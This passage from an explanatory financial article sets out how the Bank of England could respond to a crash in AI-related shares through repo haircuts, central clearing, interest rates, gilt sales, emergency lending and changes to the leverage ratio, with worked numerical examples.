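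Roberts-Sklar also pointed out that repo markets had held up in April 2025 and after the Middle East war began. But the main non-bank borrowers now rely on them much more. Dealers' net lending to these borrowers has risen from £100 billion to £200 billion since 2023, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*.

The Bank is considering minimum haircuts. A haircut is the gap between the value of the gilts a borrower hands over and the cash it gets for them. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow £98 million against £100 million of gilts and must find the other £2 million itself. This sets a ceiling on its leverage:

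Maximum leverage = 1 / haircut = 1 / 0.02 = 50

Without a haircut, only the lender's tolerance limits how much a fund can borrow. The Bank found that large hedge funds, pension funds and LDI funds did a disproportionate share of zero-haircut repo, and that several smaller banks never asked for a haircut on gilts.

Haircuts matter most when they change suddenly. If a fund has borrowed against £2 billion of gilts with no haircut and its nervous lender asks for 2% the next morning, the fund has to find £40 million at once and may sell gilts to get it. Under a permanent minimum, the fund would have provided that money while markets were calm. But a 2% minimum would hardly restrain a fund whose assets were 20 times its capital, so the effect on leverage depends on the level of the minimum, which the Bank has yet to choose.

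Many funds own one gilt and have bet against a similar one, so their overall risk is smaller than the size of their loans suggests. *We won't copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that a senior Bank official has promised to calculate any minimum haircut on the whole portfolio. That would spare funds with offsetting positions, though such positions can lose money together, as holders of French bonds found in October.

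The Bank also wants more trades to go through central clearing. A clearing house would stand between borrower and lender and guarantee the trade to both. Suppose a dealer borrows £9 billion from a money market fund and lends £10 billion to a hedge fund. Without clearing, the full £10 billion loan counts on the dealer's balance sheet. If both trades go through the same clearing house and mature on the same day, the dealer may be able to count only the £1 billion difference, which leaves it room to lend more.

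The Bank estimates that this could free up to £19 billion of dealers' capacity in normal times and £24 billion in a crisis. For comparison, hedge funds cut their gilt repo borrowing by £19 billion after the war began. The extra capacity would help in an episode of that size but might not be enough in a much larger one.

Hedge funds object that clearing could make panics worse. Their trade body, the Alternative Investment Management Association, warned the Bank of "new vulnerabilities", according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress*. Its members fear that clearing would push funds from longer loans, such as two-week ones, towards loans they must renew every day. If its lender withdraws, a fund that borrows overnight may have to sell assets the next morning rather than gradually over the rest of a longer loan.

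The association represents the borrowers who would bear some of the cost, but its objection is serious. Most hedge fund borrowing against gilts is already very short-term, which limits how much worse it could get. The association wants the Bank to wait for evidence from the United States, where clearing of Treasury repo becomes compulsory in June 2027. The Bank has said that it will not copy the American rules in full, that it has not chosen which reforms to adopt, and that they are likely to take years. It plans to publish a roadmap in the first half of 2027, so an AI crash before then would hit the repo market as it is now.

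The French sell-off showed one way that losses in other markets could affect the gilt market. According to Hedgeweek, the Bank found that losses on French bonds led some hedge fund managers to cut their positions elsewhere, including in gilt repo. The cuts did little harm, but these managers might respond the same way to losses on AI shares.

### Cutting interest rates

Bank Rate stood at 3.75% in September 2026, so the Monetary Policy Committee had much more room to cut than in March 2020, when the rate was 0.75%. The obstacle to cutting was inflation, which the Bank expected to pass 4% before the end of the year. Three committee members already wanted to raise rates.

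Andrew Bailey said that if the war continued and the danger of second-round effects grew, "it is likely that policy may have to tighten" (Lyon, 2026, *Bank of England HOLDS interest rates and overhauls bond sale programme*). Second-round effects occur when workers ask for higher pay to cover their energy bills and companies raise prices to cover the higher wages, so inflation continues after energy prices settle. The majority had not yet seen signs of second-round effects.

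A crash would make second-round effects less likely, because people who fear for their jobs seldom win large pay rises. Interest rates also take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation, so members could cut rates while inflation was still above 4% if they expected it to fall. Rising oil prices would make this hard to justify. Cuts would reach many homeowners slowly, because most British mortgages have rates fixed for two to five years.

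### Slowing the bond sales

The Bank could also sell fewer gilts, which would leave investors with fewer to buy, but it has already used most of its scope to do so. In the year to September 2026 it planned to reduce its holdings by £70 billion. According to Financial News' *Healey lowers Bank of England gilt portfolio limit* (2026), the plan it announced that month reduces them by an average of £46 billion a year until the end of 2034, with £20 billion of that coming from sales and the rest from maturing gilts.

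The Bank will keep £120 billion of its longest-dated gilts to back banknotes, and it will not sell any gilts that mature before 2035. The campaign group Positive Money welcomed the decision to pause active sales for now (*Bank of England pauses active QT*, 2026). If a crash came during the pause, the Bank would have no active sales to stop.

When sales resume, the Bank intends to sell its gilts to the Government instead of to investors, if the Treasury agrees. The Government would still need to raise the money, probably by issuing new gilts, so investors would lend roughly as much as before. But the Government could choose the maturities that were easiest to sell. In a crash, it could avoid adding to the supply of thirty-year gilts, whose yields are most exposed to worries about public debt.

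The market's reaction in September suggests that the change in bond sales has a modest effect on yields. Lyon reports that the ten-year gilt yield fell by 0.09 percentage points that afternoon and the two-year yield by 0.08. The change in bond sales caused only part of these falls, because investors were also relieved that no additional members had voted for a rate rise. In the gilt crisis of 2022, the ten-year yield rose by ten times as much in three days.

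### Emergency loans and gilt purchases

The Bank already lends large sums against good collateral. According to EconoTimes, its weekly operations have £242 billion outstanding to about 110 participants, made up of £147 billion in one-week loans and £95 billion in six-month loans. A bank that needs cash in a crash can borrow more this way without selling its gilts. Since 2025 the Bank has also been able to lend directly to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds that have signed up in advance. Hedge funds cannot use that facility and would depend on dealers to pass the money on.

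If loans failed to stop forced selling, the Bank could buy gilts, as it did in 2022. Purchases work quickly because sellers know the Bank has unlimited sterling to spend. But because the Bank pays by creating money, it would again have to keep the purchases small and brief while inflation was high.

Bond purchases also cannot fix the underlying problem if investors are selling because they doubt that a government will control its debts. *Central banks, bond markets and fiscal credibility* (Thomas, 2026) reports warnings from senior central bankers that emergency action can give governments time, but that lasting stability depends on what governments do. If the Bank kept buying while the Government avoided hard decisions, investors might conclude that the Bank had given up on its inflation target and demand even higher yields.

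Rescues also create a longer-term problem. A hedge fund that expects the Bank to step in and limit its losses can borrow more in good times. This is a strong reason to reform repo before the next crisis.

### The dispute over looser capital rules

The Committee has been relaxing some of the rules that protect banks while warning about rising risks. In December 2025, it cut its benchmark for Tier 1 capital from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025). Tier 1 consists of CET1 plus certain bonds that absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble. At 13%, the same capital can support nearly 8% more risk-weighted assets than at 14%.

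The Committee gave three reasons: banks' assets had become less risky on average, some banks had become less important to the system, and regulators had got better at measuring risk. The benchmark is meant to balance the costs and benefits of capital over the long run. After consulting banks and others, the Committee reaffirmed the figure in June.

The timing is questionable, because the Bank said in its Financial Stability Report that same month that risks had increased during 2025. The new benchmark is equivalent to a CET1 ratio of about 11%, which is where the banks ended up after the stress test's imagined recession. If they ran their capital down to 11% in good times and then lost the same 3.5 percentage points as in the test, they would be left with 7.5%. That is still above the basic international minimum of 4.5%, but it leaves much less room for a second shock. Banks usually hold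 more capital than the rules require, so they are unlikely to fall to 11%, and doing so would take time.

Risk weights can also be wrong. The Committee found some evidence that banks' assets had become safer, but it noted growth in complex and opaque lending, whose risks are hard to measure. The leverage ratio guards against errors in the weights by comparing capital with a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. It matters most for repo and other low-risk business that needs little capital under the risk-weighted rules.

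The Committee now plans to loosen the leverage ratio as well. For a bank that lends only in the UK and has a systemic buffer of 2% of risk-weighted assets, the rules would change roughly as follows:

| Part of the leverage requirement | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% | 3% |
| General buffer, releasable in a crisis | None | 0.25% |
| Buffer for systemically important banks | 0.7% | 1% |
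| Countercyclical buffer | 0.7% | None |
| Total | 4.65% | 4.25% |

The reduction across all the large banks would be smaller, at about 0.2 percentage points, once the Bank's stress-test requirements are included. The Committee says it is correcting an unintended tightening of the leverage ratio. When it raised the normal level of the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2% in 2019, it adjusted the risk-weighted rules to keep total requirements about the same, but did not adjust the leverage ratio.

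Some Committee members objected in June that the change might encourage more borrowing in financial markets and weaken the gilt market. Most replied that the effect on market leverage would probably be small, that the benefits outweighed it, and that other tools, such as the repo reforms, were better suited to the problem. Some still thought regulators would need extra measures for certain firms important in sterling markets. The Committee agreed to look into this before its September meeting.

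The Committee's findings partly supported the objectors. Financial News reports that the reforms could raise the leverage capacity of British banks with large market businesses by about 5%, and that the Committee judged the increase in bank leverage would be "meaningful" if the banks used all of this extra capacity. The Committee also found that hedge funds might borrow more from prime brokers to buy shares, which would increase the risk of sharp falls in share prices and of losses for the brokers.

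Suppose a prime broker lends a fund £80 million towards £100 million of chip shares. If the shares fall by 25% before the broker can sell them, the fund loses its £20 million and the broker loses £5 million. Prime brokers lost more than $10 billion this way in 2021, when the American investment firm Archegos collapsed.

Looser rules could also help in a crash, because dealers with spare capacity can buy gilts and lend to funds when others are selling. But if dealers had already lent the extra 5% to hedge funds, the reform would have increased forced selling without leaving more capacity to absorb it. A releasable buffer avoids this problem because banks cannot freely use it in good times, but the new general buffer is only 0.25% of exposures.

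The Bank expects to consult on the leverage reforms in early 2027, and its roadmap for repo is due in the first half of that year. Most members were relying on minimum haircuts to restrain hedge funds, which could borrow more if the Bank loosened the leverage ratio before the haircuts took effect.
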